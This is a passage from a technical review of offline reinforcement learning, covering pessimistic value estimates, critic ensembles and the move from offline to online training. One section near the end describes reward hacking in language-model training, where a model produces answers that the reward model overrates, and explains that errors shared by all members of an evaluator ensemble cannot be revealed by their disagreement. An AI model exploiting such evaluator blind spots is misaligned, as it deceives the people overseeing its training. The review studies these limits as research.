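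The second step holds because the agent chose the action with the highest score. The last step has a factor of 2 because the best action's average may be too low by as much as its penalty, and the agent then subtracts that penalty too. The chosen action is therefore worth at least 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, so it cannot be one of the twenty worthless actions. This bound does not depend on the penalties of those twenty actions.

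For longer tasks, Jin and colleagues apply the penalty at each step, working backwards from the end of the episode. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, falls short of the best policy by at most twice the sum of the penalties along that policy's path. The same argument holds for any other policy, so good data on one good policy guarantee a result nearly as good as that policy. If the data cover the path well, the possible shortfall shrinks as one over the square root of the number of recorded episodes. With only one attempt at the good action in the data, the penalty is 3, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

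Jin and colleagues also worked out a suitable penalty for linear environments, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The resulting worst-case guarantee is the best possible, up to factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the episode. Deep networks don't have a known set of features, so it is hard to calculate a penalty that reliably exceeds their error.

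In the tabular analysis, CQL's penalty depends on how the policy's action probabilities compare with those in the data, so it does not measure uncertainty in this sense. If a new policy always takes an action that makes up 1% of the records in some state, the balanced penalty is 99α, whether that 1% is one attempt or 1,000. The theory allows a smaller α as the data grow, but a single α for the whole dataset still does not distinguish rare actions from poorly measured ones.

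### When pessimism goes too far

In *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021) looked for this drawback in mixtures of random and expert data, where CQL had done best. They built datasets of 1 million transitions for the walker and the two-legged runner, and raised the share of random behaviour from 50% to 90%. CQL's scores fell as that share rose, even though the last mixture still contained 100,000 expert transitions. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because the number of expert transitions also fell.

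Zhang and colleagues' method groups similar transitions and trains more often on the small groups. It also weakens CQL's penalty by leaving departures from the data unpenalized up to a threshold Δ in each state. In the two-action example, the average shortfall per update was 2.25α. With Δ = 1, it falls to 1.25α. With Δ above 2.25, it disappears, along with any protection against sampling error. They report results that match or beat earlier methods on most tasks.

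*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets a floor under the pessimism. Its method, MCQ, trains recorded actions towards their ordinary targets and trains untried actions towards

(highest estimate among actions supported by the data in that state) − δ,

where δ is a small positive number. In state s₁ of the earlier example, with δ = 0.1, MCQ trains the untried action's false estimate of 5 towards 0.9. The maximum is then the recorded action's true value of 1, and the correct target passes back to earlier states. CQL would have gone on lowering the untried action long after it had stopped affecting the maximum.

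When values are stored in a table, MCQ leads to the same choices as BCQ's rule of considering only recorded actions, and the resulting policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. MCQ should have an advantage with neural networks, where pushing an untried action's estimate very low can also lower the estimates of good actions nearby. With a network, MCQ also needs a way to decide which actions the data support, so it samples ten actions from a generative model of the data and takes the highest estimate among them.

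The 2022 paper gives a bound on the overestimation this can cause. If the model's action probabilities differ from the true ones by at most ε in total variation (half the summed differences), the excess is at most

[1 − (1 − 2ε)^N] × r_max/(1 − γ),

where N is the number of samples and r_max is the largest reward. The paper concludes from this that no severe overestimation will occur. With ε = 0.05, ten samples, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, however, the bound is about 65 out of a maximum possible return of 100. Even with ε = 0.01 it is about 18. The bound is reassuring only if the generative model is almost perfect.

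The benchmark results are better evidence. These are average scores over twelve D4RL datasets, which exclude the pure expert data:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 36.5 |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 |
| CQL | 59.1 |
| IQL | 59.9 |
| MCQ built on TD3 | 68.4 |
| MCQ built on SAC | 72.8 |

The largest gains were on poor data. On random hopper data, the TD3 version scored 31.0 and CQL 7.9. On the runner's mixture of partly trained and expert data, TD3+BC scored higher than MCQ, 90.7 to 85.4. MCQ also benefited from having its weight on untried actions chosen separately for each dataset from seven options. A purely offline learner couldn't make that choice by checking scores in the real environment.

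### Borrowing values from nearby actions

MCQ gives all untried actions in a state the same target, however close they are to the data. Yao, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Offline RL with Smooth OOD Generalization in Convex Hull and Its Neighborhood* that an untried action near a recorded one should have a similar value. Their algorithm applies this idea within the convex hull of the recorded state-action pairs and a margin no wider than the hull itself. It trains the estimate for an untried action there towards that of a recorded neighbour, which can raise an estimate that is too low as well as lower one that is too high.

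In the earlier motor example, the recorded torques run from 0 to 0.3 and the value at 0.3 is 2.1. At a torque of 0.6, the true value is 2.4. Straight-line extrapolation gives 3.3, while copying the value at 0.3 gives 2.1. The copied value is closer to the truth and gives the agent no reason to prefer the untried torque.

Yao and colleagues prove that training moves a badly wrong estimate towards the truth if the recorded estimates are accurate and the neighbour's value is within ε of the untried action's true value. They call generalisation within the region safe, but their two safety results concern only the network's output. The first limits how far the output can differ from the output at the nearest recorded pair, and the second states that it is continuous. They then treat the true values as equally smooth, which neither result shows. Where two nearby actions have very different consequences,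 such as just missing a tree and just hitting it, the neighbour's value can be a badly wrong estimate of the untried action's value.

They report more accurate estimates than TD3+BC within the region, and better D4RL scores than earlier methods. The accuracy result is more directly relevant to their claim, because an agent can score well without accurate estimates for the actions it avoids.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

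An agent can even score well when its values are for the wrong task. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on datasets whose rewards they had replaced in one of three ways:

- Every reward was zero.
- Each reward was a random number between 0 and 1.
- Each reward was the negative of the true one.

The five algorithms tested were CQL, IQL, ATAC, PSPI and the decision transformer. ATAC and PSPI have theoretical guarantees of pessimism. The decision transformer predicts actions from a desired return and doesn't explicitly maximise anything. The experiments involved about 16,000 agents, trained on 15 D4RL locomotion datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks.

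On several hopper and walker datasets, ATAC and PSPI learned to move well when trained with each of the three kinds of wrong reward. In a few cases they did better than with the true reward. The hopper agents also stayed upright longer than the agents that had collected the data, although none of the wrong rewards favoured staying upright.

Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism combined with how people collect data. A hopper's recording ends when it falls, so the data contain nothing after a fall. A pessimistic learner gives falling a very low value because it leads outside the data, so the agent avoids falling whatever the rewards are. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, though it requires only low values for leaving the data, not a goal of surviving.

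An example shows how strong the pessimism must be. Suppose the true reward for standing is 1 per step, but the learner receives −1 instead. With a discount factor of 0.9, standing forever is worth −10. Falling gives a reward of −1 and leads to a state outside the data. If the learner gives that state a value of −20, falling is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19, so the agent stands. If the value is only −5, falling is worth −5.5, so the agent falls over to escape the negative rewards.

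For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions that marked the end of an episode from the hopper and walker data. If they had kept those transitions, a fall would have ended the episode with a future value of 0. That is better than a long series of negative rewards, so the reversed reward would have favoured falling.

Pessimism alone makes an agent stay within the data for as long as possible. Whether the agent also does the task depends on the data. Li and colleagues call data positively biased when every policy that stays within the data and scores well on the wrong reward is also near-optimal for the true one. They prove that if such data also cover the best policy, a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm learns a near-optimal policy from the wrong rewards.

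Expert data meet this condition because the only way to stay within them is to act like the expert. Poor data can also meet it if bad episodes end early, since the longest episodes are then the best. In the robot arm data, recordings of failed attempts stopped after 500 steps, while successful attempts ended in a state the learner could treat as lasting forever. ATAC and PSPI, trained on these data with the wrong rewards, generally matched or beat imitation, even on goals absent from the data.

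The effect weakened or disappeared in several cases:

- The replay data for the hopper and walker contain many different ways of staying upright, some of them poor. Agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true one.
- Every episode for the two-legged runner lasts 1,000 steps, so survival gives no information about quality. With wrong rewards, agents at best roughly matched the recorded behaviour in most cases. On the mixture of partly trained and expert data, they did worse the more the rewards differed from the true ones.
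- Less pessimistic algorithms were less reliable. IQL was more robust than CQL on the hopper and walker. The report on CQL is inconsistent, since it describes nearly complete failure on all the walker datasets but also expert-level performance on the walker's expert data.

The choice of reward mostly didn't affect the decision transformer, but that is little evidence about pessimism because the algorithm doesn't maximise returns.

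These results complicate the case for diverse data. Such data helps an agent with the right rewards find better policies, but it gives an agent with the wrong rewards more ways to do the wrong thing while staying within the data. Li and colleagues also warn that if the data is biased against what the user wants, even the right rewards may not lead to the right behaviour.

The results also affect how to interpret the benchmark scores. Li and colleagues suggest also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to measure how much of its score depends on the reward. Eight of the twelve datasets in the MCQ comparison come from the hopper and the walker, where staying upright accounts for much of the score. An algorithm may average higher on those tasks because it stays within the data more reliably, even if its value estimates are no more accurate.

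## Using disagreement between critics as a warning

CQL penalises actions for being rare in the data, but Jin and colleagues' guarantee needs a penalty that reflects how uncertain the value is. A learner with a table can estimate this uncertainty by counting attempts, but in continuous control almost every state-action pair occurs once or never. The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of critics with the same design but different random starting weights. Training brings their estimates closer together on recorded actions, but they can still differ on other actions, so their spread may show how weakly the data determine the value.

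### Missing data and random outcomes

Disagreement between critics is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the data contain 1,000 attempts. Every critic estimates a value of about 5, so the critics agree even though no one can predict the next reward. Researchers call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and more data won't reduce it.

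An ensemble's variance doesn't by itself distinguish random outcomes from unfamiliar conditions, as *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates the two with critics that predict the whole distribution of returns. It treats differences between the critics' distributions as epistemic uncertainty and the spread of their averaged distribution as aleatoric uncertainty.

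The critics in an ensemble can also agree on a value that is too high because of a lucky outcome in the data. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and zero otherwise, and the only attempt in the data received the 10. Critics that differ only in their starting weights can all fit the value of 10 exactly, although the true value is 1. Training each critic on a different random sample of the data helps, because some samples leave out the lucky attempt.

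### What taking the minimum does

The simplest way to use disagreement is to put the lowest of the critics' estimates in the training target. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected minimum lies a known number of standard deviations below the mean. The table shows this for state s₁ from the earlier example, where the untried action has a true value of 0 and the recorded action has a true value of 1. The critics' assumed estimates average 5 for the untried action, with a standard deviation of 3, and 1 for the recorded action, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

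| Critics | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean | Untried action | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.3 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −2.5 | 0.75 |

The agent still prefers the untried action with two critics, but prefers the recorded one with ten. The deduction grows slowly with the number of critics, since going from 10 to 100 adds only about one standard deviation.

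The two-critic version is clipped double Q-learning, which TD3 introduced for agents that collect their own data. Its target is r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)), so it always uses the lower estimate, unlike ordinary double Q-learning. *RE-SAC* (2026) notes that the lower of two estimates equals their average minus half the difference between them. Estimates of 5 and 3 give 4 − 1 = 3, but if both critics estimate 5, the target uses 5 with nothing subtracted.

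### How many critics the minimum needs

An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, tested whether taking the minimum of the critics' estimates could replace the other offline methods. Their algorithm, SAC-N, increases the number of critics in the standard algorithm SAC from two to N and uses the lowest estimate both in the targets and to train the actor. With ten critics on the two-legged runner, the gap between the average and lowest estimates was much larger for random actions than for actions from the behaviour policy. The minimum therefore penalised unfamiliar actions more heavily, without any model of the data.

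The number of critics they needed varied widely. EDAC, their second algorithm, adds a term that makes the critics differ more.

| Task | Critics in SAC-N | Critics in EDAC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner | 10 | 10 |
| Walker | 20, or 100 with expert data | 10 |
| Hopper | 200 or 500 | 50 |
| Robot hand | 100 | 20 or 50 |

The number of critics required for the hopper is consistent with the earlier finding that even the lowest of 20 critics' value estimates was far too high. An and colleagues also report that five or fewer critics were enough when the data came from a learning agent's replay buffer.

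They attributed the need for large ensembles to critics whose estimates slope the same way. In the earlier motor example, the data stop at a torque of 0.3, where the value is 2.1 and rising by 4 per unit of torque. If three critics agree on 2.1 but have slopes of 3.8, 4 and 4.2, they estimate the value of full torque as 4.76, 4.9 and 5.04. The lowest is still far above the true value of 0. If one critic had a slope of −4 instead, its estimate would be −0.7, and taking the minimum would no longer make full torque look better than a torque of 0.3.

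The critics' disagreement about an action near a recorded one is roughly the distance between the two actions multiplied by the spread of the critics' slopes in that direction. Actions can have many dimensions, so even the critics in a large ensemble may have similar slopes along one of them. EDAC penalises critics for having similar slopes at recorded actions. The critics can still agree on the values of those actions, but their estimates diverge as soon as the action changes.

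With 50 critics on the hopper, adding this penalty at moderate strength raised the score from 7.3 to 101.6 on partly trained data and from 2.3 to 110.1 on expert data. On random data, it lowered the score from 25.3 to 6.7. Simply rewarding disagreement on recorded actions failed on the walker's expert data, where values either exploded or fell far too low. The warning depends on how much more the critics disagree on untried actions than on recorded ones.

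These are some of the benchmark scores, with CQL's taken from An and colleagues' own runs:

| Task and data | Imitation | SAC with 2 critics | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, partly trained | 43.2 | 55.2 | 46.9 | 67.5 | 65.9 |
| Hopper, partly trained | 54.1 | 0.8 | 61.9 | 100.3 | 101.6 |
| Walker, partly trained | 70.9 | −0.3 | 79.5 | 87.9 | 92.5 |
| Average of 18 locomotion datasets | 49.9 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 84.5 | 85.2 |
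| Robot hand turning a pen, human demonstrations | 25.8 | 4.3 | 35.2 | 9.5 | 52.1 |

Both ensemble methods beat CQL on average, and their policies chose actions further from the recorded ones. SAC-N did badly on the human demonstrations, which contain only 5,000 transitions. An and colleagues also tuned the number of critics and the strength of the penalty, which is difficult without testing policies in the real environment.

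EDAC's success is weaker evidence that disagreement measures uncertainty, because its penalty creates disagreement around every recorded action, whether or not the values there are hard to predict. To that extent, EDAC is another way of lowering the values of untried actions.

Other researchers have replaced the minimum with more flexible rules. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the critics' estimates for all the actions in a state as a set of plausible values and plans against that set. SAC-N is a special case of this method. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) learns how to combine the critics during training and reports that fixing the rule in advance consistently lowered performance.

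### When shared targets reverse the penalty

SAC-N and EDAC train every critic towards the same target, which contains the lowest estimate. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed that sharing a pessimistic target can make the final estimates optimistic. They compared two ways of training an ensemble and then subtracting the standard deviation of its estimates from their mean:

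- With independent targets, each critic i trains towards r + γQᵢ(s′, a′), using only its own estimate.
- With shared targets, every critic trains towards r + γ(mean − standard deviation), computed across the ensemble at (s′, a′).

The difference comes from the way updates spread through a network. Let the matrix C describe how raising the targets of recorded pairs changes the estimates for the next pairs. In very wide networks, the effect of all the updates is

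B = 1 + γC + γ²C² + …

With independent targets, B is applied to each critic's deviation, and the penalty is the standard deviation of the results, so it can't be negative. With shared targets, the penalty comes from computing the standard deviations first and then applying B to them. Some entries of C can be negative, because raising one estimate can lower another, and a negative entry can turn this penalty into a bonus.

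For example, suppose the critics' standard deviation is 1 at next pair P and 3 at next pair R, and that lowering the target computed from R by 1 raises the estimate at P by 0.8. With shared targets and γ = 0.9, the deduction of 3 at R lowers that target by 2.7, which raises the estimate at P by 2.16. P's own deduction is 1, so its final estimate is 1.16 higher than it would be without pessimism. With independent targets and unrelated deviations at P and R, P's final penalty is √(1² + 2.16²), or about 2.4.

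Ghasemipour and colleagues checked that this can happen without contrived numbers. They ran 1,000 simulations on datasets of five episodes with five steps each, using random states, actions and rewards, and represented values with linear models. After discarding the simulations in which learning could diverge, they found 221 in which at least one state-action pair received a bonus instead of a penalty.

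Shared targets can also hide where an uncertain value came from. In another experiment, an agent moves right along a line towards a reward, and the data have a gap in the middle. Values to the left of the gap should be uncertain, because the agent must cross it, while values to the right should not. Sixty-four critics with independent targets showed this pattern. With a shared target, every critic learns the same number, so uncertainty about the gap can lower that number but can't make the critics disagree about values to the left. Shared pessimistic targets still gave reasonable lower estimates in this experiment, so the reversal isn't inevitable.

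The MSG algorithm trains the critics independently and trains the actor on their mean estimate minus four or eight standard deviations. Most of the maze runs also included a mild penalty like CQL's. The table compares MSG's scores with IQL's published results.

| Maze and data | IQL | MSG, 4 critics | MSG, 64 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, "diverse" | 70.0 | 83.0 | 88.6 |
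| Large, "play" | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, "diverse" | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

After a two-line code change replaced the independent targets with shared ones, the agents failed completely in these mazes. MSG's scores are the best of eight settings for each dataset, but that selection alone can't explain a difference this large.

The evidence from locomotion is less clear. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that with 4 critics a shared minimum matched MSG, but with 64 critics it did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. However, An and colleagues got excellent results on the same robots using shared minimums over hundreds of critics. Differences in tuning and implementation may explain the conflict.

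Sharing weights also caused problems. Ensembles take a lot of compute, so Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three designs that need less, including one where the critics share every layer except the last. These worked on the locomotion tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. Even fully separate critics needed extra pessimism when the data came only from experts. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that without examples of bad actions, an ensemble can't predict a useful range of values for them.

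### Errors the critics share

Training critics separately doesn't make their errors independent. Critics with the same architecture and data may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, as the three in the motor example did. *CARE-VI* (2026) points out that disagreement measures only how critics' errors differ, so it can't reveal an error they share.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. It concerns automatic judges of language-model answers, but the same arithmetic applies to critics. If each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the expected disagreement is

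σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

If each of J critics has error variance σ² and any two critics' errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average score has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]. With five critics and σ² = 1, independent errors give a disagreement (the expected variance of the scores around their average) of 0.8, and the average's error variance is 0.2. If the correlation is 0.9, disagreement falls to 0.08 and the average's error variance rises to 0.92, so the ensemble appears ten times more certain even though its average is much less accurate.

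Few experiments have directly tested how often this happens with real critics. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) tested critics that predict safety costs instead of rewards. For each of 15 fixed policies, the study removed one region of the training data, retrained the critics, and measured how well their disagreement identified the missing region. The measure was AUC, the chance that a random input from the region has higher disagreement than one from outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Removing the region raised AUC by 0.168 in one comparison and 0.099 in another, relative to removing the same amount of data without leaving a gap.

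Disagreement therefore responds modestly to missing data. Finding a gap in the data is also easier than finding an error, because an estimate inside the gap may be correct. Hou and colleagues warn that their result doesn't make disagreement a general measure of error, since critics can agree because they share a bias or disagree because of harmless instability in training.

*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, across 18 simulated control tasks, early disagreement between two critics in one run accounted for 77% of the variation in how much separately trained runs later disagreed. This supports using two critics to predict whether another run would give a different value. It doesn't show that either value is right, because separate runs can share the same bias.

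*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses an ensemble of critics to rank possible treatments for sepsis. It learns values only from recorded treatments, as IQL does, and reports the critics' disagreement beside each value as a secondary, heuristic safeguard.

### Random prior functions

One response is to build disagreement into the critics so that only data can remove it. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proposed adding a fixed random function gᵢ to each critic's trained function fᵢ, so that critic i's estimate is fᵢ(x) + gᵢ(x).

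Suppose the correct value at a recorded input is 1, and two critics' random functions output 0.4 and −0.7 there. Training makes their adjustable parts output 0.6 and 1.7, so both estimates are 1. Far from the data, training has not made the adjustable parts compensate for the random functions, so the estimates should differ.

Whether critics with added random functions disagree away from the data depends on the functions used. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compared several designs on a curve with gaps between clusters of data. Disagreement disappeared in the gaps for an ordinary ensemble and for critics with the usual random ReLU networks added. Those random networks were almost straight lines over the range tested, so if a critic's trainable part cancelled its random network at the clusters, it could also cancel it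 between them. When the random functions were sums of cosine waves, disagreement grew with distance from the data.

The designer still has to choose how quickly the waves vary, and so has to assume how far from the data the critics' predictions can be trusted. If nearby actions can have very different consequences, as when one steering angle just misses a tree and a slightly different one hits it, slowly varying waves may produce too little disagreement between the critics.

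Bootstrapping adds another difficulty. When a critic includes a fixed random function g, its adjustable part learns as if the reward were

r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a).

If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the random function g is 0.4 at the current state-action pair and −0.7 at the next, the adjustable part trains as if the reward were −1.03. The targets then spread this noise to earlier states. Diaz-Bone and colleagues avoid this by using separate networks to learn the reward's value, cancel the random function, and pass the remaining uncertainty back to earlier time steps.

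The method was tested on a simulated task of swinging up a pole, using data from one partly trained policy. Compared with ordinary bootstrapping, it made disagreement between critics better at detecting states the policy rarely visits and more closely correlated with the actual error in the values. These results support using disagreement as a warning, but they come from a single task and policy.

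### The same problem in reward models

Researchers have found similar limits in reward models, which score a language model's answers to predict how much people would like them. Training a language model to maximise these scores can lead to reward hacking, where the language model produces answers that the reward model overrates, much as an actor finds actions that a critic overrates.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models in an ensemble reduced reward hacking. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Some kinds of reward hacking remained because every member made similar errors.

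Later researchers have mostly tried to make the members more varied or reduce the computation they need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), they have tried sharing most of the network between members, training small add-on modules for each member, and averaging the weights of separately trained models. More variety can reduce the errors that members share, but it can't reveal those that remain. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that, without outside evidence or an additional assumption about the errors, an ensemble's scores and disagreement can't identify an error that all its members make on particular answers. For a critic, the most direct outside evidence is the return the agent receives after taking the action.

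## How acting in the world corrects false values

When an agent acts on an overestimate, it also tests that estimate. In the earlier example, state s₁ has a recorded action worth 1 and an untried action that is worth 0 but has an estimated value of 5. An agent that can act takes the untried action, gets no reward, and adds that result to its data. If each attempt moves the estimate halfway to the return, it falls from 5 to 2.5, then 1.25, then 0.63. Because the estimate is now below 1, the agent switches to the recorded action, and the target for the move into s₁ returns to its correct value of 0.9.

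The correction usually stops there. The estimate is still 0.63 too high, but the agent no longer acts on it.

Underestimates don't correct themselves in this way. If the untried action were really worth 3 but had an estimate of −5, an agent that always took the best-looking action would never try it, so the estimate would stay wrong. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) explain in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that exploitation (taking the action that looks best) corrects overestimates, but correcting underestimates requires exploration. The simplest kind of exploration is to act at random now and then. An agent that picks randomly between two actions on 1% of its steps takes the underrated one about once in 200 visits to that state.

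Acting can even create underestimates. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, while another always gives 2. If the first few attempts at the better action give nothing, its estimated value can fall below 2, and the agent then stops collecting the data that would raise the estimate.

### Two learners, one stream of data

In the concurrent Hopper experiment, a passive learner had already failed on data that were good enough for the agent collecting them. Ostrovski and colleagues turned that comparison into a general method they call tandem learning. They modelled it on a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Held and Hein, who linked the movements of two young animals. Both animals saw the same things, but only the one that controlled the movement developed adequate vision.

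In the basic version of the experiment, two Double DQN agents start with different random weights and train on the same batches of data in the same order, but only the active agent chooses the actions that produce the data. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive agent's network strongly overestimated some values, and these overestimates kept growing.

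Preferring different actions isn't always harmful, since many moves in a game may be equally good. The passive agent coped well with Pong, which has only three actions and many states where no choice has irreversible consequences.

Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time, mostly on four games, to find out what caused the gap.

| Factor | Change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
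| Bootstrapping | The passive agent's targets come entirely from the active agent's networks | Slightly smaller |
| Data | The active agent takes more random actions | Much smaller |
| Data | The game sometimes ignores an action and repeats the previous one | Little change |
| Data | The passive agent draws on a longer history of experience | Opens more slowly, but usually still opens |
| Data | 10–20% of the passive agent's data comes from its own play | Much smaller |
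| Data | Half of the passive agent's data comes from its own play | Gone |
| Function approximation | The passive network copies the active network's values for every action | Much smaller, and gone in some games |
| Function approximation | The agents share every layer but the last | Gone |

When the passive agent trained on the active agent's targets, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it. They attribute it to missing data combined with a flexible network that extrapolates badly. Their evidence on network size is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on how width and depth affect the gap between the two agents.

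A second version of the experiment removed the difference in starting weights. The researchers trained an agent, copied it, and then stopped training the original but let it keep playing. The copy trained on the original's new data. The copy's performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though the data came from the same policy it had started with.

The copy also failed when it was trained to fit the actual returns, with no bootstrapping and no maximum in its targets. It predicted the returns of the recorded behaviour well, but its values for actions that the original rarely took were inaccurate, and sometimes one of those actions had the highest value. Bootstrapping can explain how values grow into the millions, but one moderately wrong value for a rare action is enough to make a policy perform badly.

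Training keeps changing the network's errors, so even data from an earlier version of the agent may not test the actions that the current version overrates. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture more broadly that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data without strong regularisation or some other built-in bias. Agarwal and colleagues got good results from complete training logs, which is evidence against the broadest form of this conjecture. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the results differ because those logs hold much more data.

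### When acting doesn't correct the error

Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020), in *DisCor*, call the self-correcting loop "corrective feedback" and show that it can fail even when an agent collects its own data. The loop works well when a decision has no later consequences, because the target is then the reward. With bootstrapping, the target can be wrong, and visiting the current state more often then trains its value towards the wrong number.

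They illustrate this with seven states arranged as a tree. Each episode starts at the top, and the agent goes left or right until it reaches one of four bottom states, where its last action earns a reward. The correct values higher up all depend on the values at the bottom. But if the agent goes left and right equally often, it visits each bottom state in only one episode out of four. In a tree with eleven levels, it would visit each bottom state about once in 1,024 episodes.

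If values are stored in a table, this uneven coverage only slows learning. In the example, however, the function approximator treats some states as alike, so an update at one changes the values of the others. Frequent updates with wrong targets can then undo correct values elsewhere before the rare visits to the bottom restore them.

Kumar and colleagues prove that Q-learning can need at least on the order of γ^(−H) rounds of updates in certain problems with 2^H states, even when the features can represent the correct values almost perfectly. This bound grows exponentially with H but can still be small. With γ = 0.9 and H = 20, which means about a million states, it is only about 8.

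Their experiments are better evidence that the effect matters. In some small problems, they gave the algorithm every possible transition, so it had nothing left to explore, and weighted the transitions by how often the current policy would visit them. The value error fell at first but then settled well above zero, although the network could represent the correct values. Using data from all past policies made this less common, but the error still jumped at times, and returns fell when it did.

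The DisCor algorithm gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. It trains a second network to estimate Δ, the error that has built up in the value of each state-action pair, and weights each transition in proportion to

exp(−γΔ(s′, a′)/τ),

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. With γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, a transition whose next pair has an estimated error of 0.5 counts about 23 times as much as one whose next pair has an estimated error of 4. In the tree, learning would therefore start at the bottom, where the targets are real rewards, and work upwards.

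On a benchmark of ten robot-arm tasks learned together, DisCor's success rate was 1.5 times that of SAC. After 500,000 steps, DisCor had made progress on seven tasks and SAC on three. The benefit was small on the usual simulated walking and running tasks, which SAC already handles well. Ordinary corrective feedback therefore seems good enough for many tasks, but less reliable when rewards are rare or noisy, or when one network has to learn many tasks.

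The loop also can't correct a state's value if the agent never reaches that state. Suppose the critic overrates room D from the first example but underrates the side door that leads to it. The agent never opens the door, so no experience lowers the estimate for D. The false value does no harm until something else puts the agent in the room.

Even when the loop works, the agent learns that an action is bad only after taking it. The agent in s₁ needed three disappointing attempts, which matters little when each one loses a reward of 1. Repeated attempts are not acceptable if the action breaks a robot or harms a patient. Simulated benchmarks mostly hide this problem, because a new episode starts after each failure.

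### Why performance drops when an offline agent goes online

An agent trained offline often gets worse before it improves once it starts acting, even though this approach should combine a good starting policy with the correction that comes from acting. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many methods for this transition either lose performance early or learn slowly, sometimes with almost no improvement. Their own method increases exploration gradually, depending on how well the agent is doing.

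Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, traced CQL's early drop in performance to its low value estimates. Suppose the pretrained policy's action is worth 8, but CQL estimates it at 2. Once online, the agent tries a different action and gets a return of 4. The new estimate of 4 is accurate, but it is higher than the false 2, so the agent gives up the better action. Performance recovers only when the old action's estimate has risen too. In their experiments, performance recovered while CQL's values were adjusting to the true scale.

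Their remedy, calibrated Q-learning or Cal-QL, stops CQL from pushing values below those of the behaviour policy. In the part of CQL's penalty that lowers estimates, it replaces Q(s, a) with

max(Q(s, a), V_B(s)),

where V_B(s) is the behaviour policy's value, usually taken from the recorded returns. Once an estimate is below V_B(s), lowering it further no longer reduces the penalty. If V_B(s) is 5 in the example, the good action keeps an estimate of about 5 or more, and the action worth 4 can't displace it. An action worth 6 still might, so calibration limits the drop without ruling it out.

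The table gives averages over 11 maze and robot-manipulation tasks. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible performance during online training, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Method | Score before going online | Score after | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
| IQL | 50 | 69 | 0.38 |
| CQL, then SAC without pessimism | 42 | 29 | 0.69 |
| SAC from scratch, with the old data in its buffer | – | 23 | 0.86 |
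| Cal-QL | 44 | 90 | 0.22 |

CQL did much worse on some tasks than its average suggests. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, CQL's score fell from 55 to 13, while Cal-QL's rose from 79 to 99. Calibration helped most when the data covered a narrow range of behaviour. With diverse maze data, CQL's values were already on roughly the right scale, and the two methods did about equally well.

Online training can also look successful or unsuccessful depending on when it ends. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) reports that further training with IQL lowered average performance in almost every setting tested. It also describes performance that dropped sharply, then recovered and ended above its starting level after a million steps.

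### Whether the agent still needs the old data

Cal-QL keeps training on the offline dataset alongside the new experience. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning without the offline data in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. On a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly 0% and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate also fell and then recovered, but it had difficulty rising above its starting level.

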